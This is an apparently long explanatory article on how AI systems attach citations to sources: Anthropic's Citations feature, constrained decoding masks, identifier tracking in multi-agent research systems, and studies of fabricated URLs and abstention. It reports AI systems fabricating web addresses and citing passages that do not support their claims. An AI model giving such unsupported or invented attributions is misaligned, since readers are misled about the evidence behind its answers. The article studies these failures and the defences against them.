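The sentence has 19 characters, and the space after it makes 20. A developer can copy the first 20 characters from the original file and check that they equal `cited_text`. The citation for the sky runs from 20 to 36. Since Claude doesn't write `cited_text`, Anthropic doesn't charge for it as output, whereas a developer using Yeung's basic version pays for every discarded quotation.

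For a PDF, the location is a range of pages. A start of 1 and an end of 2 means page 1 only, because the range excludes its end number. The citation still includes the cited sentence, so a program can search the page for it. Anthropic's cookbook page on the feature has sample code that does this and highlights the result. For ready-made blocks, the location is a range of block numbers.

For PDFs, the software copies the exact text it extracted from the file, which may differ slightly from what a person sees on the page. In one of the cookbook's examples, "self-improvement" breaks across two lines, and the returned quotation has an invisible control character in place of the hyphen. The sample code has to remove such characters before it searches the page. Claude can't cite pictures or scanned documents without extractable text, because there is no text to copy.

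The positions that OpenAI's web search tool returns mark the part of the answer that a link belongs to, so a reader who wants the evidence has to open the page and look for it. Anthropic's range marks the evidence in the source itself, and the text block shows which part of the answer that evidence belongs to. Claude makes this connection as it writes. If a developer streams the answer, each citation arrives inside its text block instead of being added after a later search for matching text.

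### What Anthropic promises and what it guarantees

Anthropic tells developers that citations "return the exact passages that support each claim". Its announcement of the feature (Anthropic, 2025) went further and described citations as references to the passages that Claude uses to write its answers. The actual guarantee is much narrower. In the May 2026 version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents", which it could do because software extracts the quoted text from the document. Extraction can guarantee a quotation's wording and location, but not that the passage supports the claim or that Claude used it to write the answer, since both depend on what Claude chose to cite.

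If Claude cited S1 for the claim that the drug prevents strokes, all six fields could be correct and the claim would still lack support.

Many developers use a model to extract particular facts from a document, such as the dose and the number of patients in a trial. For this, the November 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation recommends a prompt that asks for one line per fact with a citation for each, and a program that reads the lines. The program should check that every fact has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. If the prompt requires the output to be only JSON, the request succeeds, but the response may contain few citations or none.

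A missing citation is sometimes correct. In one of the cookbook's examples, a pet shop's article explains its loyalty programme, and the developer uses the context field to warn that nobody has updated the article for a year. Claude correctly passes the warning on to the customer, but it can't cite the context field, so the reader can't tell the warning from something Claude made up.

Sometimes a citation covers too much of the answer. In another cookbook example, one text block in Claude's reply about a research paper lists four steps in a training method. The whole list has a single citation, to two long sentences. Those sentences contain all four steps, but the reader has to match them up, and the citation would look the same if Claude had added a step that the paper never mentions.

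The performance figures in Anthropic's announcement provide little evidence about whether the cited passages support the claims. The company reports that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most customers' own solutions in its internal tests. Endex, which makes AI software for finance, said that its source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0% and that its answers had 20% more references. The 0% is believable because software copies the passages, which should prevent these errors even when a reference points to the wrong sentence.

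### Letting the model copy under control

Pointers work well when the developer is willing to quote whole chunks. A model that writes its own quotation can end it mid-sentence, and masks like GopherCite's are still used for this. Yeginbergen and colleagues, for example, restricted both quotations and identifiers in their experiments. Two papers from October 2026 measure how well controlled copying works.

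In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce specific passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, and to copy long random keys. An answer counted only if it matched the requested passage exactly, including where it started and stopped. Three small open models succeeded 51.9% of the time on average, but only 13.7% of the time on contracts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, still scored only 56.0% on contracts.

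The models made two kinds of mistakes. Sometimes they miscopied text in the middle of a passage, as when one wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" inside a random key. They also stopped in the wrong place, which is more relevant to citations. One model had to quote the full procedure for a laboratory experiment. It copied the first sentence correctly but stopped there, leaving out the sentence that described the control group.

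A strict mask, which allows only continuations found in the source, should prevent the first mistake but can't prevent the second. The results are consistent with this. The average score with the mask was 51.6%, no better than without it. The mask raised the score on code from 76.9% to 89.4%, but the score on contracts was zero because the models had to put the clauses inside JSON, which probably needs extra characters that the mask blocks.

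Zhang and colleagues therefore built CopyGen, which concentrates on where to stop. Once the model's output overlaps with a stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes to copy the next part, often a hundred tokens or more, and checks the proposal token by token. For each token it computes a margin:

margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

When the margin is well above zero, the model clearly favors continuing to copy. Most errors occur where the margin is close to zero. CopyGen adds a small learned correction to the margin and accepts tokens only as long as the total stays above zero. This raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also made the models about 15 times faster, because they no longer generated long passages one token at a time. Training the models on the copying tasks helped more, bringing the average to 91.3%, or 95.2% with CopyGen added.

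A perfect copy that runs one sentence too long also counts as a failure, so these numbers aren't rates of misquotation. Unlike a pointer, CopyGen doesn't guarantee an exact copy, because it changes the probabilities of tokens without ruling any out.

Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, guarantee exact source text by making the model copy the whole input and insert tags around the relevant parts. At each step, a mask allows only the next piece of the input or a tag. The software tracks how far the model has copied, so it can locate each tagged passage exactly, even when the same text appears more than once. If the name "Charles" occurs five times in a document, for example, a quotation alone doesn't show which occurrence it refers to.

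Štulc and Drchal tried the method with six open models on six collections of texts, for tasks such as finding names, translation errors and the answers to legal questions. Of 255,312 outputs, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input. In all 56, a model that reasons before answering had run out of room or never finished its reasoning. With the same prompts and no mask, 34.6% of outputs contained wrong text. They also tested the common alternative of having the model quote a few words of context and then searching the input for them. The search failed to find 8.5% of those quotations on average, and 22.4% in the legal texts.

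The models almost always tagged real text, but often the wrong text. On the legal questions, the tagged passages averaged 138 characters, while the right answers averaged 63. Searching for quoted context was less reliable, but it gave more accurate results overall on four of the six collections, even though it lost some passages. Štulc and Drchal warn that users who mistake the guarantee of exact text for a guarantee of correctness would trust wrong answers. Copying a long document to mark one sentence is also slow, and on the legal texts it took 3.6 times as many tokens as the alternative when the models answered without reasoning first. The method also needs access to the model's token scores, so customers of hosted chat models can't use it.

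### How much text to quote

Chunk size limits which passages a model can choose to cite. Anthropic's cookbook tests the Citations feature with two chunk sizes, using a pet shop customer's question about why an order has no tracking number yet. With sentence-sized chunks, Claude cites two sentences from a help article, one explaining that the number will arrive by email when the order ships and the other giving a contact if it hasn't come within 48 hours. With the whole article as one chunk, Claude gives much the same answer but cites all six sentences, four of which are about tracking a parcel already on its way. A reader can check six sentences quickly, but if the chunk were a full page of a contract, they would have to search the page for the evidence, and ruling out a wrong page would take just as long.

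Small chunks can cut off the words that a sentence depends on. Willison tried the feature on an article about the year's developments in language models. Claude wrote that the "GPT-4 barrier" had been completely broken and cited two sentences, the first of which reads, "I'm relieved that this has changed completely in the past twelve months." The word "this" refers to something in an earlier sentence, which Claude didn't cite. Readers can guess the meaning from the second cited sentence, which is about how many models now rank above GPT-4, but often a citation won't include such a clue.

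A missing qualification is worse than a missing reference because the reader can't see that anything was left out. Suppose that S1 and S2 were neighbouring sentences in one article about the blood-pressure drug. A reader who knows that high blood pressure causes strokes would see S1 alone as fair evidence for a claim about strokes. If the chunk were the paragraph, the box beside the claim would also contain S2, "The trial did not measure strokes." Claude may cite both sentences together even when the chunks are small, but then the reader depends on the model to include the sentence that counts against its claim.

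Yeung settled on paragraphs because a page is too much to read beside an answer, and advised developers to put the breaks where a reader would expect them. Paragraphs are a sensible default, but the right length varies a lot, even for a single question. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that answers questions about research papers only with exact passages from them. To test it, they marked by hand the parts of retrieved sections that best answered each query. For one query about parsing, they kept a single 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character section of one paper, and 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in a section of another.

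Models do only moderately well at this selection. Recski and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of selected words that were right with the share of right words that were selected. A perfect match scores 100. The best system, a small model trained for the task, scored 53.6, and the best general language model scored 48.7. The test had only 20 queries and 100 sections, and the researchers found many of their own choices debatable, so they could not expect any system to score near 100. Every word the systems returned came from the source, but their selections differed from the human selection about as often as they matched it.

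Chunk size also affects the trade-off between omitting relevant text and including irrelevant text. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeLLM* with medical guidelines, where either error can do harm. In one version, they prompted the model to copy the sentences that answered a clinician's question. In the other, the model gave only the line numbers of the relevant text, and software fetched the lines. They compared the words in each result with a reference answer. In the table, precision is the share of returned words that belonged in the answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer that the result included.

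| Guidelines and model | Method | Average words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hospital guidelines, GPT-OSS-120B | Copying | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Short hospital guidelines, GPT-OSS-120B | Line numbers | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Long national guidelines, GPT-5-mini | Copying | 69 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Long national guidelines, GPT-5-mini | Line numbers | 441 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

When models cited line numbers instead of copying passages, they returned more of the answer but also more text around it. On the long guidelines, GPT-5-mini returned 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. The models may have selected so many lines because citing another ten adds almost nothing to the output, whereas copying them requires generating every token.

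Ive and colleagues still prefer line numbers, because in a hospital a missing instruction is more dangerous than an unnecessary one. Three clinicians reviewed the line-number answers to 96 questions about the short guidelines. They found no major omissions, and judged 62.5% of the answers to be just right and 29% to contain something unnecessary. The clinicians didn't review the copied answers, so the two methods can be compared only by counting words. That count may favour line numbers on the short guidelines, because the researchers made the reference answers by selecting lines.

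An interface can show more than the sentence the model cited. A program can use Anthropic's character positions to find the cited sentence in the document, print the whole paragraph, and highlight the sentence within it. A reader checking the claim about strokes would then see S1 marked as the evidence, with S2 right after it.

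## Keeping source identifiers intact in multi-step research agents

The methods described so far work best when software fetches all the sources before the model starts writing. A research agent searches, reads and searches again, often many times, before it writes its report. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant called Munin that a research group can run on its own computers. For one long report, Munin finds about 100 papers, reads 25 to 30 in full, and calls the model about 35 times. A source identifier has to stay intact through all these steps to lead the reader to the right page.

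### Why a growing retrieval set is harder to restrict

If software lists the allowed identifiers after the first search, the list is out of date after the second. When one model does all the work, the software can easily fix this by adding every page it fetches to a single list and building the mask or schema from that list just before the model writes the report. But agents also cite sources in the notes they make along the way, so the software needs an up-to-date list for those too.

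If every search numbers its results from 1, then after five searches the model's input contains five different pages numbered 3. The marker "[3]" passes any check for valid numbers but doesn't show which of them is cited. OpenAI avoids this with identifiers such as "turn1file0". The number after "turn" goes up by one each time the model calls a tool, and the last number distinguishes the files that the call returned.

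Under this scheme, a page that turns up in two searches gets two identifiers. Both lead to the right page, but the reference list may show one source as two. Munin merges duplicates by comparing DOIs, preprint numbers and titles, because a preprint and its published version are one work with two DOIs. Merging is also risky, because a figure may have changed between the preprint and the published version.

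Tracking source identifiers gets even harder when several agents search at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the research feature in Claude. A lead agent makes a plan and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. For example, the lead agent divides the work among subagents when asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. If each subagent counted its own searches from zero, several would return a source labeled "turn0file0", so the software would need a shared counter or a prefix for each agent.

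Subagents don't have access to one another's sources, because each has its own context window, the text that a model can process at once. Anthropic's system cuts off the lead agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the agent first saves its plan to a separate memory. The cutoff could also remove a list of sources that existed only in the context, which is a good reason to keep the list in ordinary software.

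### One passage from search result to reference list

Suppose an agent is writing a report on blood-pressure drugs. The third result of its second search is a page with two sentences from the earlier example: "The drug lowered average systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg" and "The trial did not measure strokes." The software gives the page a permanent identifier, P17, because the next search will assign the number 3 to another page.

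A reading agent opens the page and writes the note "Lowers systolic pressure by 4 mmHg, so prevents strokes (P17)." The identifier is intact, but the note attaches it to a conclusion about strokes that the page doesn't contain. This is probably the most damaging error in the whole process, because every later step can work correctly and still pass it on.

Notes can lose the link between a claim and its source. If a note condenses four pages into one sentence and lists all four identifiers at the end, the writer can't tell which page a figure came from. If the note omits that page's identifier, the writer has to guess the source or leave the claim uncited.

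The writing model has the notes but not the pages. It drafts "The drug prevents strokes [P17]", which matches the note. It could also write P71 by mistake, and constrained decoding would not prevent the mistake if P71 is another page in the retrieval set.

Finally, software replaces the identifiers with the numbers that readers see, usually in order of appearance. If the identifiers are plain numbers, the program has to change them all at once. A program that tries to swap sources 1 and 2 by changing every 1 to a 2, and then every 2 to a 1, leaves both sets of citations pointing to source 1. Renumbering should come last because a model that edits the draft afterward may delete a citation or move a paragraph, and the numbers will no longer match the list.

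Fischer and colleagues identify three steps at which information gets lost: from quotation to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. Munin's notes therefore have separate fields for the claim, its value and unit, the supporting quotation, the reference, and the question the note helps answer. The writing model works from the original quotations rather than from summaries of summaries. In the example, the sentence about 4 mmHg would appear next to the words "prevents strokes", and the model might detect the mismatch.

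Separate fields also let software compare the values that different papers give for the same quantity and flag disagreements without using a model. A field in each citation records whether Munin read the full text, only the abstract, or a snippet, so readers can see if, for example, it read only the abstracts of 70 of a report's 100 sources.

An agent can misread a source even when its note contains a genuine quotation. Munin's reading agent must quote the exact sentence behind each answer or report that it found none, but Fischer and colleagues found that it misinterpreted a real sentence in about 9% of the answers it gave.

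### Agents that write web addresses

Many systems have let the model write the web address itself, often with poor results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results.

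In the Tow Center's tests, more than half of the responses from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 cited fabricated or broken URLs. Grok 3's answers to 200 prompts included 154 citations that led to error pages. Grok often identified the right article but linked to a URL that didn't exist. The Tow Center did not count invented URLs separately from real pages that had gone offline, and the tools it tested are long out of date.

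Rao and colleagues did separate the two in April 2026, and their range for addresses that had probably never existed was 3% to 13%. Citeformer's documentation has the same range in the sentence "RAG systems still fabricate 3–13% of cited URLs". That wording is too broad, because the range covers commercial systems built on models from 2024 and 2025 and doesn't apply to a system in which software supplies the addresses.

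The study also compared two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, with eight models that had simpler search. Overall, 10.7% of the web addresses the agents cited had probably never existed, versus 4.8% for the other models. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine patterns from the pages it has read into a plausible new address.

But the two agents had very different error rates. Google's gave about 113 addresses per question, and 13.3% of them had probably never existed. OpenAI's gave about 41, with a rate of 3.5%, which is lower than the average for the simpler systems. Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses, so their combined rate of 10.7% mostly reflects that one product. The number of steps can't fully explain these rates, and Rao and colleagues think the way a system connects retrieval to writing matters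 more than how many addresses it produces.

About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy, which would be expected if the agent had copied real addresses from an outdated search index. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with simpler search had an archived copy. This suggests that those models generated addresses instead of copying them, although the number of dead links was small because each model gave only 296 to 402 addresses.

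An agent can also check the URLs it cites before it finishes. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program, urlhealth, that tries to open each URL and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. The share of dead URLs fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, did worse. It ran the check but kept proposing URLs the program had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction.

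The urlhealth program could not determine the status of 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. A more basic limitation is that urlhealth checks only whether a page opens, so if the agent has swapped the addresses of two real pages, both pass.

### Keys that software expands

The alternative is to give the model an opaque key, an identifier with no meaning of its own that software later replaces with the full record. Three recent systems do this to different degrees.

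*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* describes MCP-DBLP, software that connects a model to DBLP, a computer science bibliography with over six million publications. As soon as the model selects a paper to cite, it sends MCP-DBLP the paper's DBLP key and the label it will use in the text. MCP-DBLP fetches the record from DBLP and adds it to a collection. At the end, it writes the collection to a file and returns only the file's location to the model.

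The timing is deliberate because the model is less likely to corrupt a key it has just seen than one it has to recall at the end of a long conversation. If DBLP has no such key, the model immediately gets an error message and can try again.

The paper tests the design on 104 vague descriptions of papers, such as "hybrid algorithm paper on auvs task by Sun 2024". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find each paper and produce a complete record. The test compared three setups: ordinary web search, DBLP search with the model writing the records, and DBLP search with software copying the records. The table gives averages over three runs.

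| Outcome | Web search | DBLP, model writes record | DBLP, software copies record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Incomplete details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With web search, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Those errors disappeared once it could search DBLP, even when it still wrote the records itself. Copying the records directly made them more complete, because the model had been leaving out DOIs, volumes and page numbers. The test favours copying because the correct answers also came from DBLP, so a copied record is bound to match once the model has picked the right paper.

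Copying did not reduce the number of wrong papers, which made up 15% to 19% of the results with every method. The paper attributes these errors to vague descriptions such as "Chaki ieee25", which fits several publications, and suggests asking the user which one they meant. The software also accepts any key that DBLP recognises, so the model's citations are limited to papers in DBLP but not to the ones it retrieved.

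*CiteLLM* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a text editor for researchers in which software, not the model, writes the citation keys. The researcher highlights a sentence that needs a source, and the model chooses a preprint server, writes search terms, and ranks the papers it finds. The editor also shows the three paragraphs from each paper that best match the sentence. When the researcher clicks on a paper, the software inserts its key in the text and adds its record to the reference file.

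Hong and colleagues tested the CiteLLM editor on 40 sentences from published papers, with five references for each. All of its references were real, compared with 74% of those from ChatGPT with internet access. Experts judged that 84% of CiteLLM's references were relevant and supported the sentence, about the same as for ChatGPT's real references (84.5%) and more than for a plain Google Scholar search (64%).

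The paper also reports that ChatGPT gave at least one "directly usable" reference for only 30% of the sentences, compared with 87.5% for CiteLLM. The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. About 125 of ChatGPT's 200 references were both real and supportive. Since ChatGPT gave five references per sentence, those 125 must have covered at least 25 of the 40 sentences, or 63%. The experts evidently required something more of a usable reference, but the paper doesn't specify what.

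Munin is the least strict of the three about what the model may write. Its main model can request a document by DOI, preprint number, internal identifier, web address or title. Fischer and colleagues allow titles because a model that must supply a DOI it doesn't have will make up a plausible one. The worst outcome is a made-up DOI that belongs to a real paper, because the reading agent then quotes that paper accurately but it is the wrong source. Someone reading the log would spot a wrong title immediately, but few would recognise a wrong DOI.

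Ordinary software, without a language model, matches each reference to a document. If a title fits several documents, the software returns all the candidates instead of picking the top one. It also flags any DOI that appears neither in the user's question nor in an earlier search result. After the answer is complete, further checks look for web addresses, papers and author surnames that no tool returned, and attach a warning if they find any.

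Munin uses a fully opaque key for data, but not for citations. When the reading agent extracts a table from a paper, the main model receives a key and five sample rows. The model can describe the table, but it can't miscopy the remaining values because it never receives them.

To test for false citations, Fischer and colleagues asked Munin about 100 nonexistent papers, 80 by DOI and 20 by title and content, with each of three models. None of the 300 answers cited a paper from the group's collection in place of the missing one. This is good evidence that Munin doesn't substitute real papers for nonexistent ones, but the test did not follow identifiers through a long report.

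An identifier can be wrong before an agent starts work. When Munin's software adds a paper to the collection, it sometimes picks up a DOI from the paper's reference list instead of the paper's own. To avoid combining one paper's text with another's title and authors, the software compares the paper's title with the one in the outside record for that DOI and rejects the record if they differ too much. An automatic audit flagged wrong titles on 22.4% of the papers that group members had uploaded. Manual review found that 30% to 40% of those flags were false alarms, so roughly one uploaded paper in seven had a wrong title.

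### Adding citations in a final pass

Anthropic's research feature deals with lost identifiers by assigning citations at the end. Once the lead agent has enough material, the system passes all the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the report and the documents to work out where each citation belongs. Anthropic says this ensures proper attribution for every claim.

This design has an advantage over relying on notes because the citation agent can go back to the documents. If a subagent's note left out P17, the citation agent can still find the sentence about 4 mmHg and cite the page. It can also number the sources once, after all searching ends.

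But this is *after-the-fact citation*, in which the system writes the report before it looks for sources. The citation agent therefore looks for a passage that fits the claim, which may not be the passage the claim came from. If two pages give the same figure, the agent may cite the one that no subagent used.

The citation agent also can't repair a claim that went wrong in the notes. According to jc-aiwiki's *Anthropic Cookbook research agent prompts*, a summary of prompts that Anthropic has published, the citation step adds sources without rewriting the report. If the draft says that the drug prevents strokes, the agent can read on P17 that the trial did not measure strokes, but it can't change the sentence. It can only leave the claim without a source or cite a page that doesn't support it.

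## What happens when no retrieved passage fits the claim

Anthropic's citation agent can't change the sentence about strokes, but a model that is still writing its answer can choose what to say. Suppose the model has passages S1, S2 and S3 about the blood-pressure drug, and the user asks whether the drug prevents strokes. None of the passages supports saying that it does. The model can make the claim anyway and cite one of them: "The drug prevents strokes [S1]." It can write the same sentence without a citation. Or it can abstain, by leaving the claim out or marking it as unsupported.

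The system can abstain and still tell the user something useful. S2 supports the sentence "The trial did not measure strokes", which comes close to answering the question. But S2 exists only because someone wrote down what the trial left out. More often, a search that finds nothing on a subject returns passages about related subjects that don't mention the missing one.

### Required and optional citations

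The developer controls which of these outcomes are possible, mainly by choosing when a citation is required. Citeformer's "auto" policy makes citations optional, so it allows all three. According to citeformer's *§10 Contracts*, a separate check then reports missing citations after the model has finished. The "quotes_only" policy is nearly as loose, because a model can avoid the requirement by paraphrasing.

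The "required" policy is very different. Its grammar has this rule for a sentence:

`sentence ::= content cite-group sent-end`

The grammar requires every sentence to contain some prose, then one or more citations, then a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so the model can't leave a claim uncited. This also makes it awkward for the model to say openly that evidence is missing. "The passages give no evidence about strokes" would need a source number too, and a reader may wonder what that source is supposed to show. The model can avoid this only by dropping the subject and writing about something the passages do cover. Albis-Burdige acknowledges in the citeformer documentation that a model with irrelevant passages "has to cite them anyway".

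All three policies protect equally against nonexistent sources, because the mask covers every marker the model writes. Compulsory citations increase coverage, but when the evidence is missing, the model can only do this by citing passages that don't support the claim.

Some systems apply the citation requirement to the answer as a whole. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of AI search agents, the software sent back any answer that had no valid citation, with instructions to keep the substance of the draft, cite factual claims from the sources already found, and not search again. This happened to 121 of 219 Grok answers and to none in the main GPT runs. The repair is harmless if the model had good sources and only left out the citation markers. But if a claim never had any evidence, these instructions leave the model little choice but to cite a passage that doesn't fit.

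Software can also abstain for the model. Yeginbergen and colleagues' program prints "Cannot answer using provided documents" after its last retry fails. That message depends on whether the model produced a citation in the right format, which is only loosely related to whether the documents contain an answer.

### What masking does to the probabilities

The arithmetic of constrained decoding shows how a missing source becomes a wrong one. Suppose the model has written "The drug prevents strokes" and opened a citation marker. It gives a probability of 0.90 to S7, which is not in the retrieval set. Perhaps it remembers a review article in which reference 7 was a trial about strokes. The remaining 0.10 is divided among the three real passages. If each label is a single token, the mask has this effect:

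| Label | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| S7 (not retrieved) | 0.90 | 0 |
| S1 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| S2 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| S3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Without the mask, the model would cite S7 nine times in ten, and a simple program could catch the error by checking whether S7 exists. The mask forces the model to cite a real passage, so it replaces a fabricated source with a wrong attribution, which a check of identifiers can't catch. The claim is still unsupported, but someone now has to read the passage to find out. Three times in ten, the model will cite S2, which states that nobody in the trial measured strokes.

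*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the total probability of the allowed tokens the feasible mass, α. In the example, α is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. An allowed token t with original probability p(t) gets a new probability q(t) = p(t) / α.

To measure how far the mask has moved the model from its own preferences, Reddy and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is the average of ln(q(t) / p(t)), weighted by the new probabilities, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. For every allowed token the ratio q(t) / p(t) is 1/α, so the average is simple to work out:

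divergence = Σ q(t) × ln(1/α) = −ln α

For α = 0.10, the divergence is 2.30 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), which means that each allowed label has become ten times as likely as it was under the model. If the model had given the three real passages a total probability of 0.99, the divergence would be only 0.01 nats.

Redistributing the lost probability more cleverly wouldn't help. Reddy and colleagues point out that, of all the distributions that give forbidden tokens no probability, the rescaled one diverges least from the original. But the proportions it preserves come from the remaining tenth of the model's probability, and reflect only which of three unsuitable passages was least unlikely.

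In the finished answer, "[S1]" looks the same whether α was 0.10 or 0.99. A developer who runs the model could record α at each marker and treat low values as a warning. This seems worth trying, but the warning would be noisy because the required format can also lower α. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON. Without the mask, the model would most likely begin with ordinary words, so the feasible mass is near zero at the opening symbols of the JSON. With the mask, it answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

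Their remedy is to let the model write a free draft, then produce the masked version with the draft in view. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's share of answers that were both correct and in the right format from 15.2% to 39.0%. The draft helps when the model can produce the right answer but the required format interferes. It can't do much about a missing source. If the draft cites S7, the model will probably still rank S7 highest at the citation marker, and the mask will still remove it.

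Writing the claim before the citation, as citeformer's grammar and the format that Yeginbergen and colleagues use both require, makes this worse. The model has already written "The drug prevents strokes" when the mask acts, so the mask can't change it to "The drug lowers blood pressure", which S1 would support. The mask can only affect which label comes next, and once the marker is open the model has to put a label in it. Under the "required" policy, the model may not even be able to choose whether to open the marker, because at citeformer's 240-character limit the opening bracket is the only token allowed.

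A developer could add a label such as "none" to the allowed set for the model to use when no passage fits. Suppose the model had given 0.88 to S7 and 0.02 to "none", with the other probabilities unchanged. Now α is 0.12, and after masking "none" has a probability of about 0.17. The model would choose "none" about one time in six and cite S1 half the time. So the extra label does little unless the model already tends to use it, which requires an instruction or training that makes "none" an acceptable answer.

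### Identifiers that share a first digit

Masking adds a further distortion if an identifier takes several tokens, because the software applies the mask one token at a time. Suppose the retrieval set contains passages 15, 21 and 22, each digit is a token, and without the mask the model would most likely cite passage 17, which isn't in the set.

| Identifier | Model's own probability | After masking digit by digit | After rescaling whole identifiers |
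|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (not retrieved) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.125 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The last column shows what the earlier formula would give if each identifier were one token. Masking digit by digit gives a different result. Both 1 and 2 are allowed as first digits, so the mask has no effect at the first step, and the model writes a 1 with probability 0.65, most of which comes from 17. At the second step 7 is forbidden and only 5 is left. Passage 15 therefore gets all of passage 17's probability, only because the two numbers start with the same digit. The model will now cite passage 15 about two times in three, although it originally gave that passage the lowest probability of the three.

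*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. A model with no preference should produce each of these 17 strings equally often. Under the mask, however, it starts with 0 half the time and then has to continue with zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. The mask checks whether the text is valid so far, but doesn't account for how much of the model's probability leads to a valid ending.

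The effect occurs even in an ideal model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, studied models that find documents by generating their identifiers. They assumed a model that gives every possible document its exact relevance, then restricted it to a smaller collection. The model still puts the wrong weights on the first token, because those weights include the relevance of documents outside the collection. Training the model on the collection it will search would remove the error, but that isn't practical for a retrieval set, which is different for every question.

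Özgü and colleagues train a small program to correct the probabilities, and on their main set of grammars it reduced the divergence to between a quarter and a fifth of what masking alone produced. They tested it on logical formulas and database queries, not on citations. An easier fix for citations is to use labels that are one token long. If there are only a few sources, software could instead calculate the probability of each complete identifier and rescale those probabilities. With either method, the model in the example above would cite passage 21 half the time. This is closer to the model's original probabilities, but it doesn't help the reader if none of the three passages supports the claim.

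### Answers that leave the citation out

When citations are optional, a model can avoid a bad attribution by making the claim without a source. This happens often when the model never searched, because it then has no retrieved passages to cite.

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview with 20 questions about mental health, such as "How is PTSD diagnosed?" They also used three of the questions in six languages other than English. Annotators asked each question five times as written and five times with "List your Sources." added at the end. Of the 1,140 answers, 83 (7.3%) had no citation. The rate was 14.5% for ChatGPT, 7.1% for AI Overview and 0.3% for Perplexity. It was much higher in some languages, such as 33% for ChatGPT in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 30% for AI Overview in Hindi. Annotators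 had instructions to repeat a question up to five times if an answer had no sources, so the rate for first attempts may have been higher.

A second part of the audit shows that many uncited answers come from models not running a search. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same questions to three models through the companies' developer interfaces, which record whether the model searched, and this time did not retry failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had a search tool available in all 380 requests but used it in only 50.3%. When it did not search, it cited nothing but still wrote a full answer, averaging more than 1,300 characters. Perplexity's Sonar cannot skip the search, and all its answers had citations.

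GPT-5.4-mini searched in 12.1% of requests when given the plain question and in 88.4% when the question ended with "List your Sources." The same words had little effect in the consumer products, where they raised the average number of citations in English answers from 16.6 to 19.9. Nearly all of that rise came from ChatGPT.

Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right. Many of the uncited ones probably were, since thousands of training texts describe the signs of depression. But a reader can't tell which uncited answers needed a search. This matters for the audit's requests for crisis resources, where a phone number from memory may be out of date. No restriction on citations would have caught this problem, because uncited answers have no citations to check.

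An answer can also contain citations but omit the one the user most needs. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions had the lowest citation rates in all their setups. The models tended to give the yes or no without a source and start citing a sentence or two later.

### Permission to leave a gap

The best evidence on abstention comes from *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), which presents a set of rules and approval steps for writing scientific papers with a chatbot. To test the citation rules, the researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, to write a section of about 600 words on earlier research. They supplied four real papers from the preprint server arXiv and named six subtopics to cover, but none of the papers had anything on the last two. The request also required at least one citation for every subtopic, which put pressure on the models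 to cite evidence they didn't have.

There were three such assignments, and the models wrote each one under two sets of instructions. The first set required well-cited prose with an arXiv number for every citation, and told the models to use any literature they knew. The second set, which applied Paper Pilot's rules, restricted citations to the four papers, forbade invention, and required a placeholder beginning with "TBD" wherever the papers did not cover a subtopic. Its last line read, "Placeholders are acceptable; unsupported citations are not."

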